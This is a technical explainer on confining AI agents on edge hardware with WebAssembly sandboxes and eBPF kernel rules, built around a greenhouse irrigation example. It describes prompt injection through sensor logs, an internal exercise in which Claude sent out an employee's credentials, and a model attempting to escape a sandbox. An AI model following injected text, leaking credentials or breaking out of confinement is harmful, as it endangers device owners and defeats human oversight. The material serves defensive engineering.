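# Sandboxing AI agents on edge devices with WebAssembly and eBPF

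## What is an AI agent at the edge, and what does it mean to limit its blast radius?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools, run code and act over several steps. Edge computing means computing on or near the device it serves, from microcontrollers to gateways and phones, instead of in a central data centre. People now run agents, or parts of agents, on home hubs, phones and the small Linux boards that connect sensors to the internet. A mistaken action there can open a valve or leak a password.

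An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or trigger if it erred or someone hijacked it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which covers the company's own models, splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access. Limiting the blast radius means reducing that possible damage, usually with a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts which resources the code inside it can reach. WebAssembly and eBPF both suit small hardware. WebAssembly is a portable code format that a runtime checks and executes inside a bounded memory, and eBPF is a Linux facility that runs small verified programs inside the core of the operating system.

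### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop begins with an event, such as a message from the user or a timer. The agent software puts the event in a list with the session history, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the list and produces text. If that text contains a tool call, the software parses it, runs the tool and appends the result to the list, which the model then reads again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

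For example, agent software might run on an Arm Linux board in a greenhouse. At six in the morning, a timer fires. The model outputs a request for the night's soil-moisture log, and the software reads the file and appends its contents to the model's input. The model then writes a short script to average the readings, and the software runs it and appends the result. Next, the model outputs a command to open one valve for four minutes. The software passes this command to a message broker, which relays messages between devices on the local network.

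In this sequence, the model only produced text. Ordinary software caused every effect on the world by acting on that text, and that software can be made to block an action instead. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, uses the term "action boundary" for the places where software can block an action: file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored state.

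### Why the limits sit outside the model

The agent receives the log file and the owner's instructions as one input. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how an agent joins trusted and untrusted text into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), all processed by the same layers of the model. Nothing in the architecture marks which text is an instruction and which is only material to read. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In the greenhouse, that text could arrive in a sensor's name or status field, which the board copies unchanged into the log.

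Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them, until developers adopted queries that fix in advance which part is command and which is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for commands. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can persuade to misuse its privileges, and asks for safeguards that do not depend on a language model. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), marking untrusted text with delimiters, labels and warnings helps but does not create a hard boundary.

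Training has made injection much harder, and the case for outside limits should acknowledge this. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, injection attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These are a vendor's figures for a large hosted model, and they may not carry over to sensor logs or smaller models. The second figure matters more for a device that runs unattended, because a board that reads its logs every ten minutes gives anyone who can write to them 144 attempts a day.

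Human approval is a weak substitute for sandboxing. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. An agent on an edge device may also run when nobody is there to approve its actions, such as in a greenhouse at six in the morning.

### Hardware tiers

A microcontroller is a single chip that combines a processor, a little memory and pins for sensors and motors. It typically has less than 512 kilobytes of working memory, according to Rüb and Gerhards (2026) in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, which is too little for a language model with a billion parameters. The cheapest parts have far less. *Device Context Protocol* (2026), a proposal for connecting models to such hardware, covers chips with 4 to 8 kilobytes of working memory, which is too little even for a minimal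 server for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for offering tools to models.

Linux gateways and phones have gigabytes of memory, enough to run small models. Raspberry Pi, which makes small Linux boards, reports that its Pi 5 runs Google's Gemma 4 E2B at 9 tokens a second and uses at most 1,432 megabytes of memory. Google's *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* reports 52 tokens a second for the same model on Android and 56 on iOS. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* reports that the two phone-sized versions of Gemma 4 need devices with 6 and 8 gigabytes of memory, and that they can call tools without a connection to a data centre.

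The top tier consists of network edge servers, which are full servers that a network company runs at sites near the user. Cloudflare operates such a network and sells a service that executes code written by agents. Varda, Pai and Gupta write in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that this code "needs to run somewhere", and that the place has to be secure. The main risk on these servers is that one customer's code will reach another customer's data, while in a greenhouse it is that code will reach the plumbing.

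Rüb and Gerhards propose a common design for the two lower tiers. On both, the agent has modules for perception, memory, planning, reasoning and action, a registry of tools, and a governance layer for logging and policy. On a gateway, a small local model does the planning and reasoning. On a microcontroller, fixed rules handle urgent reactions and a cloud model handles the rest. Each round trip to the cloud takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, and if the connection drops, only the fixed rules remain. In both versions, a hard-coded check with no AI in it validates every action before it takes effect, so the agent cannot, for example, overheat a boiler. The design is conceptual, and Rüb and Gerhards did not measure the check or the delays. Their farming scenario uses microcontrollers because a gateway at every measuring point in a large field would cost too much. One greenhouse needs only a single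 board, which they price at $50 to $200 or more.

### Where the model, the agent software and the code run

The hardware limits what an agent can run locally, but the agent's parts can run on different machines. CNX Software's *MimiClaw is an OpenClaw-like AI assistant for ESP32-S3 boards* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the agent's loop runs on a half-watt microcontroller board, the model runs on Anthropic's servers, and the owner reads temperatures or switches lights by chat message. The owner types the Wi-Fi password and the key to the model service into a source file before building the firmware, so both are stored on the board.

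Another way to divide the work is to send finished programs to the device. In *Wactorz*, by Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), a model running on a main machine or reached through it writes Python code, and a node such as a Raspberry Pi compiles and runs the code for as long as needed. The node makes no model calls. The parts communicate through a broker that uses MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common in home and industrial automation. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) study a related arrangement on a phone-like benchmark in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*. A cloud model writes the whole program, the device runs it over private data, and a small local model answers narrow questions as it runs. They note that most deployed assistants still keep the model in the cloud, and that models under five billion parameters complete few multi-step tasks on their own.

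A deployment can also choose between local and hosted models for each call. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-automation system built on Wactorz that used local models to sort requests and switch devices, and a hosted model only to plan and write code. It handled 39 of 43 requests correctly, the same number as when every call went to a hosted model, and spent 28% as much on hosted models. However, the local models ran on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than any gateway has.

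Moving the model from a remote server to the device changes who sees the data and what happens when the network fails, but it does little to change what a generated script can do once it runs on the device. Either model can write a command that deletes a directory, and the device will execute it. The blast radius therefore depends more on where the generated code runs than on where the model runs.

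### What the operating system provides

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls files, memory, processes and devices, and runs with far more privilege than ordinary programs. A flaw in the kernel can undo every rule it enforces.

A process is a running program with its own memory, open files and connections. The kernel keeps one process from reading another's memory, but by default it lets processes under the same user account open the same files. A script that the agent starts can therefore normally read any file the agent can read.

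A system call is a process's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file or a network connection. Programs have few other ways to affect anything outside their own memory. Pirch and colleagues point out that almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix-like machine passes through a single call. This makes system calls a natural place for a check.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Linux gives the group its own file tree, process list and network, and can cap its share of processor time and memory. The processes still use the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that they can reach may let them escape the container.

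A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization features isolate it from the host, so code that takes over the microVM's kernel must still get past that isolation to reach the host. *Cloudflare says containers are too slow for AI agent sandboxing* treats microVMs as the most strongly isolated option it compares, and suggests them for code from outside sources.

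The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the "reference monitor", which must check every action before it takes effect and either permit or reject it. The model stays outside the base because the guarantee should hold whatever text the model produces. A smaller base leaves less code in which a mistake can break the guarantee.

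Many current agents have no such division. Pirch and colleagues examined agents similar to OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and found that the model interface, tool execution, memory and file access often share one level of trust. Wactorz has a similar problem on edge hardware. It scans generated Python for forbidden operations before running it, but a script can still delete a file through a permitted standard library, and all agents in one process have the same privileges. Kasnesis and colleagues, who developed Wactorz, write that "the validator is not a sandbox" and offer a container for isolation, which holds none of the main machine's credentials and can reach only the broker.

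### Sources of harm

Anthropic distinguishes between user misuse, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Misuse can be careless as well as malicious. For example, a grower misuses the agent by telling it to get around a watering limit they find annoying.

An agent can cause harm through its own errors, without bad intent from anyone. *Device Context Protocol* describes a model that is asked to raise the temperature to 72 and sends 72 to a device that expects degrees Celsius. In the home-automation study, someone asked the fully hosted configuration to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened. The house had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the building. One small model, Gemma 4 E2B, issued commands in response to 87.2% of requests for devices that the site did not have. Across all the models tested, 53 of the 70 commands sent in response to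 such requests named a real device on the site, so checking that the device exists would not have blocked them.

Outside attackers can use prompt injection or break into the agent's software by conventional means. The categories overlap when an attacker works through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to paste a prompt into Claude that looked like routine setup work. Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt reached Claude as the user's own request, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and egress (data leaving the machine) would have stopped the attack.

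A file that the agent cannot open is safe from a careless instruction by the owner, a faulty script or an injected command. This is an advantage over defences that try to recognise bad intent, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for the same enforcement whatever the cause. Whoever sets limits on the agent's access must still consider the cause, because an outside attacker has to find a way past them, whereas an owner with the administrator's password can switch them off.

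### What the greenhouse agent could damage

The example board runs a small model, the agent software and the scripts the agent generates. The agent reads sensor logs, writes and runs short scripts, sends valve commands to the local broker, and uploads a daily summary to one web address. The board also holds a credentials file with the Wi-Fi password, the broker login and the key for the upload site. Suppose the agent runs with full administrator rights and no sandbox.

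| Asset | What the job requires | Possible damage with no limits |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials file | Logins for the broker and the upload site; scripts never need to see them | Copy every password and send it out |
| Sensor logs | Reading | Delete or falsify the record, hiding a fault |
| Irrigation valves | Short openings at sensible hours | Flood the beds or leave them dry |
| Other devices on the broker | Nothing | Switch heaters and vents, forge sensor readings |
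| Internet access | One web address | Send data anywhere, download hostile code, attack other sites |
| Daily summary | Writing and uploading it | Report false figures or carry stolen data |
| Other machines on the local network | Nothing | Probe them and log in with stolen passwords |
| The agent's own program, memory and schedule | Reading, plus a scratch folder for scripts | Plant instructions that return after every restart |
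| Operating system and other programs | Ordinary use | Erase them, install new ones, turn off updates |
| Processor time, memory and storage | A bounded share | Stall the board, and the watering with it |

The job never requires contact with the heaters or with other machines on the network, so a rule can block both and eliminate the risks in those rows without any loss to the grower. The risks in the rows for the valves and the summary can only be reduced. An agent allowed to open a valve can open it at the wrong hour, and an agent allowed to upload text can include any password it has managed to read.

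## How does WebAssembly confine the code an agent runs?

A script written by the greenhouse agent needs to read the sensor logs but not the credentials file, yet an ordinary Linux process under the agent's account can open both. WebAssembly (Wasm) code, by contrast, starts with no access to files, the network or other programs' memory, and gains only the access that the program loading and running it provides. That program is called the host, and the confined code is called the guest. On the greenhouse board, the host is the agent software together with the Wasm runtime it loads as a library.

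### From source code to machine code

Monperrus built a prototype coding agent that can execute only Wasm. It has no shell, the program through which most coding agents run commands. It can read and edit files, compile a Rust program to a Wasm module, and run that module in Wasmtime, a runtime from the Bytecode Alliance. In one session, the model wrote a 275-byte program that prints the first ten prime numbers. Wasmtime ran the compiled module, which was 1,753,265 bytes because it included Rust's standard library.

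The compiler needs limits on file access too, because a Rust program can direct it to copy any file it can read into the finished module. A hijacked greenhouse agent could use this to put the credentials file into a module before any sandbox exists. Monperrus treats the compiler as a safe gate because it translates the program without running it, but that does not stop the compiler from copying files.

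A module contains functions, a declaration of the memory they use, a list of functions it needs from outside, and a list of those it offers. Wasm instructions work on a stack of values. *WebAssembly Based Portable and Secure Sensor Interface for Internet of Things* (Ou and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a function that multiplies two 32-bit integers. The first instruction puts one integer on the stack, the second puts the other on top, and the third removes both and leaves their product.

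Before a module runs, the runtime validates it by tracking the types on each function's stack, without computing any values. In the multiplication function, the stack holds one integer, then two, then one, and the runtime checks that the last matches the declared result type. If the function multiplied with only one value on the stack, or returned a floating-point number, the runtime would reject the whole module. According to *Security model*, the documentation of a small runtime, validation proves that every instruction has the right types and every index is in range, so the interpreter never has to check these again. Validation does not check what the code is for, so a valid module can still delete every file that the host lets it change.

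The runtime then either interprets the instructions or translates them into machine code. Of Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift produces faster code and Winch compiles more quickly. A small device can also omit both and load modules compiled on another machine. This saves space, but the device must trust that machine because it receives only machine code and cannot validate the original WebAssembly.

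### Memory, calls and imports

A guest's linear memory is one continuous block of bytes, numbered from zero. It normally grows in pages of 64 KiB, and with 32-bit addresses it can reach 4 GiB. A pointer in the source program becomes a position in this block. The guest has no access to the block's address in the host's memory. If the guest attempts a read or write past the end of the block, the runtime raises a trap, which stops the guest and returns an error to the host.

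Many attacks on ordinary programs overwrite a return address, the address where the processor continues when a function ends. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that Wasm return addresses are stored in memory that only the runtime can access. A buggy guest can therefore corrupt its own data but cannot change where a function returns.

Programs also choose functions while they run, for instance to pick a decoder for each type of sensor. To make such an indirect call, a Wasm guest supplies a number, which the runtime looks up in a table of functions. The runtime checks that the number lies within the table and that the function there takes and returns the types the caller expects. If either check fails, the runtime stops the guest with a trap. The guest therefore cannot jump into the middle of a function or into bytes it has written to its own memory.

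An ordinary Linux program asks the kernel for a file through a system call, which it makes with a single machine instruction. Wasm has no equivalent instruction, so a guest can reach the outside only through its imports, which are the functions that the module lists as needed and the host supplies. A module with no imports can compute on its own memory and return an answer, but it cannot read the clock, open a file or print a line. It can still loop forever, use up memory or return a wrong answer, and these problems need other remedies.

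### One memory access in numbers

Suppose a module on the 64-bit greenhouse board has four pages of memory, or 262,144 bytes, which the runtime has placed starting at address 400,000,000,000 in the host process. An instruction that reads memory adds a 32-bit index, which the module computes as it runs, to a fixed offset, which the compiler wrote into the instruction. With an index of 5,000 and an offset of 16, the module reads from position 5,016 in its memory, which is address 400,000,005,016 in the host process.

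If a faulty script computes an index of −1, its value as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. Adding the offset of 16 gives 4,294,967,311, which needs 33 bits. If the runtime kept only 32 of them, the sum would wrap around to 15, and the guest would read the wrong data without an error. If it keeps all 33, the address lies about 4 GiB past the start of the block, where the host might store its own data.

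Wasmtime handles this on 64-bit machines without checking each access in software. By default, it reserves 4 GiB of address space for each linear memory and adds a 32 MiB guard region after it, according to *config.rs*, the source file that documents its settings. Reserving addresses uses no working memory. The processor's memory hardware allows access to the first 262,144 bytes and blocks the rest. An index of 300,000 falls in the part that the guest has not yet grown into, and the faulty index of 4,294,967,295 falls 15 bytes into the guard region. Both accesses cause a hardware fault, which Wasmtime turns into a trap. Only an instruction with a fixed offset larger than the guard region needs a software check, and such offsets are very rare. Firefox uses the same scheme.

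Wasmtime puts another guard region in front of the memory. Correctly compiled code never touches it, but it would catch a compiler bug that treated a large index as negative. The *Security* page still gives its size as 2 GB, while the current configuration file sets it to the same size as the guard after the memory, which is 32 MiB.

A 32-bit processor can address only 4 GiB in total, so Wasmtime cannot reserve this range there. It instead reserves 10 MiB with a 64 KiB guard and relies on explicit bounds checks. Each check adds the index, the offset and the number of bytes to read, without letting the sum wrap around, and compares the result with the size of the memory. Reading four bytes in the first example gives 5,020, which is below 262,144, so the read is allowed. The faulty index gives 4,294,967,315, which exceeds the memory size, so the guest traps. These checks give the same protection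 as the reserved range, but checking every access causes a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.8 times, according to Wasmtime's tuning guide.

Microcontrollers generally lack the hardware for guard regions, so they also need explicit checks. Wasm's page size is a problem on these devices too, since four pages would fill the 256 KB of memory on Ou and Yang's test board. Wasmtime supports a newer option that sets the page size to one byte, so a module's memory can be exactly 4,096 bytes. WebAssembly 3.0, released in September 2025 and covered in Cloud Native Now's *WebAssembly 3.0 Delivers Major Performance and Language Support Upgrades*, added 64-bit addresses, which allow very large memories. Such memories need explicit checks because no host can reserve the full 64-bit address range.

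### Files through WASI

The greenhouse script has to read a log, so it needs at least one import. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions through which a host can offer files, clocks, network connections and other resources. Its file functions use capabilities, which are handles that both name a resource and grant the right to use it.

An ordinary Linux program gives the kernel a path, and the kernel checks whether the user account may open that file. A WASI program must instead provide a handle to a folder and a path inside that folder. The host supplies the first handles by opening chosen folders, called preopened folders, before the program starts. The runtime rejects any path that leads outside the folder, and the program cannot refer to the rest of the disk.

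Monperrus tested this with a program that sorts lines of text. The model used Wasmtime to make one working folder available to the module as "/work". The module read three lines from a file there, sorted them in reverse and wrote a second file. The agent's log recorded the folder as part of the tool call, so a reader can tell which files the run could have changed. A log of shell commands doesn't show this, because one command can start others and access any file the account can reach.

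In the prototype, the model chooses which folders the sandbox can access on each run, so an injected instruction could make it choose the folder that holds the credentials. Monperrus's conclusion that a prompt injection can at worst get code inside the sandbox is therefore too strong for the prototype. Monperrus suggests a supervisor that rejects any folder outside the workspace, and the confinement depends on that check. In the greenhouse, the owner can list the allowed folders in a configuration file so that the model doesn't choose them.

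The prototype also passes its folders without restricting writes. To make the log folder read-only, the greenhouse software would start the runtime through Wasmtime's programming library, which lets a host set read and write permissions for each preopened folder.

### Components and the state of the standard

Core Wasm functions exchange little more than numbers. To give the host a sensor's name, a guest passes the text's position and length in its linear memory, and the host reads the text from there. Hand-written code for this is easy to get wrong. The component model, a specification built on core Wasm, handles these exchanges. Developers describe the functions in an interface language, WIT, using types such as strings, lists and records, and tools generate the code that passes them. Each component has its own memory, so a script and a log parser in separate components could exchange a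 list of readings without either being able to overwrite the other's data.

A "world" in WIT lists everything a component imports and exports. The host can read this list before running a component, and can reject one that imports network functions. The list can currently include imports the component doesn't need. Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* describes planned "optional imports", which would let a standard library support files and sockets without forcing every component built with it to import both.

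One component can also supply the functions that another imports. Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* describes a standard world for components that receive web requests and pass them to another handler. The greenhouse could use a small component of this kind to forward requests for the upload address and refuse all others. The script would call what looks like an ordinary web function, without direct access to a network connection.

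The WASI standard is usable but unfinished. Version 0.1, which offers functions modelled on Unix, is now a legacy release, though production systems still use it widely. Version 0.2, released in January 2024, rebuilt the interfaces on the component model. Version 0.3.0, released on 11 June 2026, lets the host coordinate waiting across several components, so that one can pass a slow stream of data to another. According to WASI's *Releases*, Wasmtime runs 0.3 by default from version 46, while most other tools still target 0.2.

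WASI has no version 1.0 yet. The WASI group has not defined the standard's last two phases, and the component model must first reach its own 1.0, which requires support in at least two browser engines. WASI's *Roadmap*, an older page, projected version 0.3 for 2025 and a release candidate of 1.0 for 2026. Existing programs keep working as versions change, but a gateway built to run for ten years will probably outlast the WASI version it started with.

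Support for physical hardware is less mature than support for files, as the greenhouse's needs show.

| Greenhouse task | WASI interface | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensor logs | Filesystem | Phase 3, stable release |
| Upload the daily summary | HTTP | Phase 3, stable release |
| Send a command through the broker | Messaging | Phase 2, prototypes |
| Read a sensor chip wired to the board | I2C, a common link between chips | Phase 2, prototypes |
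| Switch a relay wired to the board | GPIO, control of single pins | Phase 1, early proposal |

### Stopping runaway code

A script with read access to one folder can still stall the board, for example by looping forever. Wasmtime has two ways to stop such a loop, but the host must enable one of them.

The first is fuel, an instruction budget. The compiler adds code that subtracts from a counter as the guest runs, usually one unit for each instruction. When the counter reaches zero, the guest traps. A module given the same input and fuel always stops at the same point, however busy the board is. Monperrus gave an endless loop a billion units, and Wasmtime stopped it when they ran out.

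The second is epoch interruption, which limits the guest by elapsed time. The host keeps a shared counter and advances it at intervals, such as every ten milliseconds. The guest's compiled code compares the counter with a deadline at the start of each function and each time a loop repeats, and traps once the deadline has passed. This slows the guest less than counting instructions does, but the stopping point varies from run to run.

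Monperrus prefers fuel to a time limit, arguing that a timeout can kill a program in the middle of a write, whereas a fuel trap leaves "nothing half-applied". That is true only of a single instruction. If a script has to update two files and runs out of fuel between them, the first file stays changed.

Neither method can stop a guest while it waits inside a host function, because no guest instructions are running. If a script calls a host function to sleep for a week, it will wait the full week unless the host sets a timeout on the call. Epochs also can't interrupt an instruction that copies a block of memory, because the guest checks the deadline only once, before the copy begins. Wasmtime's configuration file gives the extreme example of an uninterruptible 128 GiB copy and recommends capping memory to keep such copies short.

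The host sets that cap through a limiter that approves or refuses each request for more memory. Without one, a 32-bit guest could grow towards 4 GiB and push the local model out of the board's memory. Wasmtime also limits the stack space for nested function calls, to 512 KiB by default, and traps a guest that exceeds it. This limit covers only guest code. If a host function overflows the thread's stack, the whole process aborts, which on the greenhouse board would mean stopping the agent software too.

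### Sensor access as a grant

WASI-SN, Ou and Yang's extension to WASI for sensors, applies the same approach to hardware. It runs on microcontroller boards under Zephyr, a small operating system for embedded devices, and lets several Wasm modules with different rights share the sensors on one board.

The interface lets a module list the sensors, turn one on or off, change a setting and read a value. The example program turns on a BME280, a common weather sensor, sets it to take a reading every second, and reads the humidity into a four-byte buffer. The runtime intercepts each call, checks that the module may read that value or change that setting and that any new setting is valid, and then calls the sensor's driver. It also blocks a module from turning off a sensor that another module is using.

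Each right covers a single function of a sensor. One module might read humidity but not temperature, and another might read both and also change the sampling rate. In the greenhouse, the averaging script would get the right to read soil moisture but not to change the sampling rate. A hijacked script that could change the rate could hide a dry bed by setting the sensor to report once a week. The official I2C proposal works at a lower level. Several chips can share one I2C link, so a host that gives a module access to the whole link grants more than one that gives it access to a single reading.

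WASI-SN also covers programs that arrive over the network. A user first requests permission from the device to read a particular value. If the device grants it, the user sends a signed Wasm module. The runtime checks the signature, then checks the module's sensor calls against the permissions before and during the run.

Ou and Yang use "capability" for something a sensor can measure, such as humidity. Their modules name a sensor with a text string and the runtime looks up the module's rights, whereas a WASI program presents a handle. The lookup makes it more important to identify the module correctly. Their tests of delay and memory use show that fine-grained sensor access is practical on a small board. They did not test attacks on the interface, so the results don't show how well the design withstands an attacker.

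### Running Python through an interpreter

Language models often write scripts in Python, which does not compile easily to Wasm. A Python program can create and execute new code as it runs, so it needs an interpreter. The usual solution is to compile the interpreter to Wasm and give it the script as data.

*Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a package that runs an agent's Python code in MicroPython, a compact version of Python for microcontrollers. The whole interpreter is a 362 KB Wasm file, which Wasmtime loads with a memory cap and a default budget of 20 million units of fuel. After each piece of code, the interpreter calls a host function that waits until the agent has more code to run, so variables persist between scripts.

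When a script runs in an interpreter compiled to Wasm, the host validates the interpreter but not the script. This does not weaken the sandbox, because the script can only make the interpreter execute Wasm instructions, which can reach only the interpreter's memory and imports. However, the fuel limit is harder to set, because it counts the interpreter's instructions and a single line of Python can use thousands of them. Willison is not confident that 20 million is the right limit. Monperrus, who runs compiled Rust, allows 20 billion. On a gateway, the owner could run a typical script on a full night's log, note the fuel it uses and allow a few times as much.

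The interpreter suits small hardware because a board that runs Python this way needs no compiler. Someone can compile the interpreter to machine code elsewhere and install it once, whereas Monperrus's agent needs a Rust compiler for every new program. However, MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library, which limits compatibility. The main version of Python also runs on WASI, but *PEP 816*, Python's policy on WASI support, lists only WASI 0.1 for releases 3.11 to 3.14, so it does not yet benefit from the component model.

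Willison released the package as an early test version and does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. AI coding tools wrote much of it. He had GPT-5.5 try to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded by the time he described the test. That result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a professional security review would provide.

### The greenhouse script in its sandbox

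To run the morning's averaging script, the agent software starts a fresh copy of the MicroPython interpreter with 16 MiB of memory and 20 million units of fuel. It preopens the log folder as "/logs" with read-only access. It supplies no network functions and no environment variables, since programs often keep passwords in those variables. It passes in the script, collects the printed output up to a fixed length, then discards the interpreter and its memory.

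| What the script tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read last night's log | Succeeds |
| Open the credentials file | Fails, because no handle leads to its folder |
| Edit or delete a log | Fails, because the handle is read-only |
| Send data to an outside address | Fails, because the host supplied no network functions |
| Loop forever | Traps when the fuel runs out |
| Build an endless string | Fails at the memory cap |
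| Print a false average | Succeeds |
| Print an instruction aimed at the model | Succeeds |

The last two rows cover output that leaves the sandbox. Printed text can cause harm even without a language model, because some terminals treat certain character sequences as commands. Wasmtime neutralises these sequences when a guest prints to a terminal. No comparable filter exists for a sentence that changes a model's behaviour. If an attacker has planted such a sentence in the log, the script may copy it into its output, which then becomes input to the model. The agent software can reduce this risk by accepting only a number from 0 to 100 as the script's result.

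### Memory errors inside the guest

The runtime checks that each memory access stays within the guest's linear memory, but not that it reaches the right variable. Suppose a log parser written in C sets aside 64 bytes for a sensor's name, and an attacker gives a sensor a 200-byte name. If the parser does not check the length, the extra 136 bytes overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer, without causing a trap, because every write is still within linear memory. The overwritten data could include the moisture threshold below which the agent waters the beds.

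Wasm protects return addresses from stack overflows, as Ou and Yang write, but their claim that it removes the need for the usual defences goes too far. Compilers for C and similar languages put arrays and other data that a pointer can reach in a second stack inside linear memory, where an overflow can overwrite neighbouring variables. Constants such as file names are in linear memory too, and the guest can write to them, while an ordinary Linux program would crash if it tried.

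An attacker who controls the guest's data can also change the numbers that select which function an indirect call runs. The type check limits the choice to functions with the same parameter and result types, but it doesn't ensure that the call reaches the one the programmer meant. If "open valve" and "close valve" both take a valve number and return nothing, the runtime will accept either one in place of the other.

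Willison's package uses 78 lines of C to connect Python code to host functions. This C code runs inside the guest, so a flaw in it should not damage the host's memory. But a flaw could make the interpreter return a wrong result without an error, or call a permitted host function with arguments that the script never supplied. Willison writes that the worst a fatal flaw could do is make the Wasm execution fail with an error, which slightly understates the risk.

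Rust and other memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Wasmtime also has an optional checker for memory errors in guests, which is off by default. On a Bytecode Alliance forum, a developer described a prototype that adds Arm's memory tagging to Wasmtime. The processor labels pieces of memory and raises a fault when a program accesses one through a pointer with the wrong label. The tags required 64-bit pointers, so the prototype had to go back to explicit bounds checks.

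### Each host function widens the boundary

Host functions run outside the sandbox, with all the rights of the agent software. The guest can use them to make privileged code act, so each function must treat its arguments as hostile. If a function adds a log's name to a folder path and accepts "../credentials" as the name, it can give the guest access to a file outside the preopened folder. A function that takes a position and length in the guest's memory has to check both before it reads there. The component model's generated code does these checks for the developer, but it adds runtime code that has to be correct. Runtimes also have flaws. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for twelve, three of them in how components pass text.

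Which functions the host offers matters as much as how well they are written. If the greenhouse script needs to send valve commands itself, the host could offer a general function that publishes any message on any of the broker's channels. The script could then control every other device on the broker without breaking any of Wasm's rules. If the host instead offers a function that accepts only a valve number and a duration of up to five minutes, the script could still water one bed at the wrong time, but it couldn't use the function to control other devices.

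## How do eBPF and other Linux kernel controls block an agent's actions?

The Wasm sandbox covers only the scripts that the greenhouse software runs inside it. The agent software is an ordinary Linux process, and so is any program it starts outside the runtime, such as a shell. If an attacker takes over one of these processes, Wasm offers no protection, but the kernel can still limit what the process does, because the process needs the kernel to open a file or make a connection.

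eBPF is one way to add such limits. Wasm encloses the code it runs, which is usually the code that the owner doesn't trust, whereas an eBPF program enforces rules on other programs. The owner supplies it, the kernel runs it, and the programs under its rules need no changes. Compiling an untrusted script to eBPF would not confine it and would bring it into the kernel.

### Writing and loading a rule

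An LSM hook is a point in the kernel where a security module can allow or deny an operation before it takes effect. Linux has hooks for opening a file, starting a program and creating a socket, which is one end of a network connection. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, eBPF programs use the same hooks as SELinux and AppArmor, two older Linux security modules. An eBPF program returns 0 to allow the operation or an error code to block it.

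In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020), a developer writes a C function and labels it with the name of the hook for changing memory permissions. The function receives a description of the memory region that a process is trying to change. It compares the region's start and end with the bounds of the heap, where programs keep much of their working data. If the region lies inside the heap, the function blocks the change by returning −EPERM, the kernel's code for "operation not permitted".

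A compiler turns the function into eBPF instructions. A loader passes these to the kernel through a system call, the kernel's verifier checks them, and the loader attaches the program to its hook. The kernel then runs the program each time a process reaches that hook. Different kernel versions can store the same field at different positions, so the loading process corrects them using BTF, a description of the running kernel's data types.

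Attaching the program creates a link, and destroying the link removes the rule. The link normally disappears when the loader exits. On an unattended board, the loader should pin the link in the kernel's BPF filesystem so that the rule survives if the loader crashes.

Several programs can attach to one hook. Each receives the previous program's result, and the example in the documentation returns any earlier error so that it cannot override a denial.

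### What the verifier proves

A memory error inside the kernel can crash the whole board or corrupt its data, so the verifier must establish that an eBPF program is safe before the program first runs.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier checks a program in two steps. It first examines the program's possible jumps and rejects the program if it contains unreachable instructions or loops, though newer kernels accept loops that the verifier can prove will end. The verifier then simulates every path from the program's first instruction. For each register, a slot that holds one value, it records whether the program has written to it and whether it holds a number or a pointer to a particular kind of memory.

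The eBPF verifier also tracks the range of values each number could hold. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test is true and a maximum of 8 on the other. It uses these ranges to decide whether a later memory access can go out of bounds.

The greenhouse rule looks up an address in a table of permitted destinations. The lookup returns a pointer to the entry, or a null pointer if there is none. The verifier rejects the program if it reads the entry without first testing for null, even if every address in use is in the table. A program with 20 such tests in a row could have over a million paths, so the verifier skips a path when it has already accepted an equally general state at the same instruction.

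A Wasm runtime can stop an invalid memory access when the guest attempts it. The eBPF verifier has to check a program before it runs, so it sometimes rejects a safe program that it cannot prove safe.

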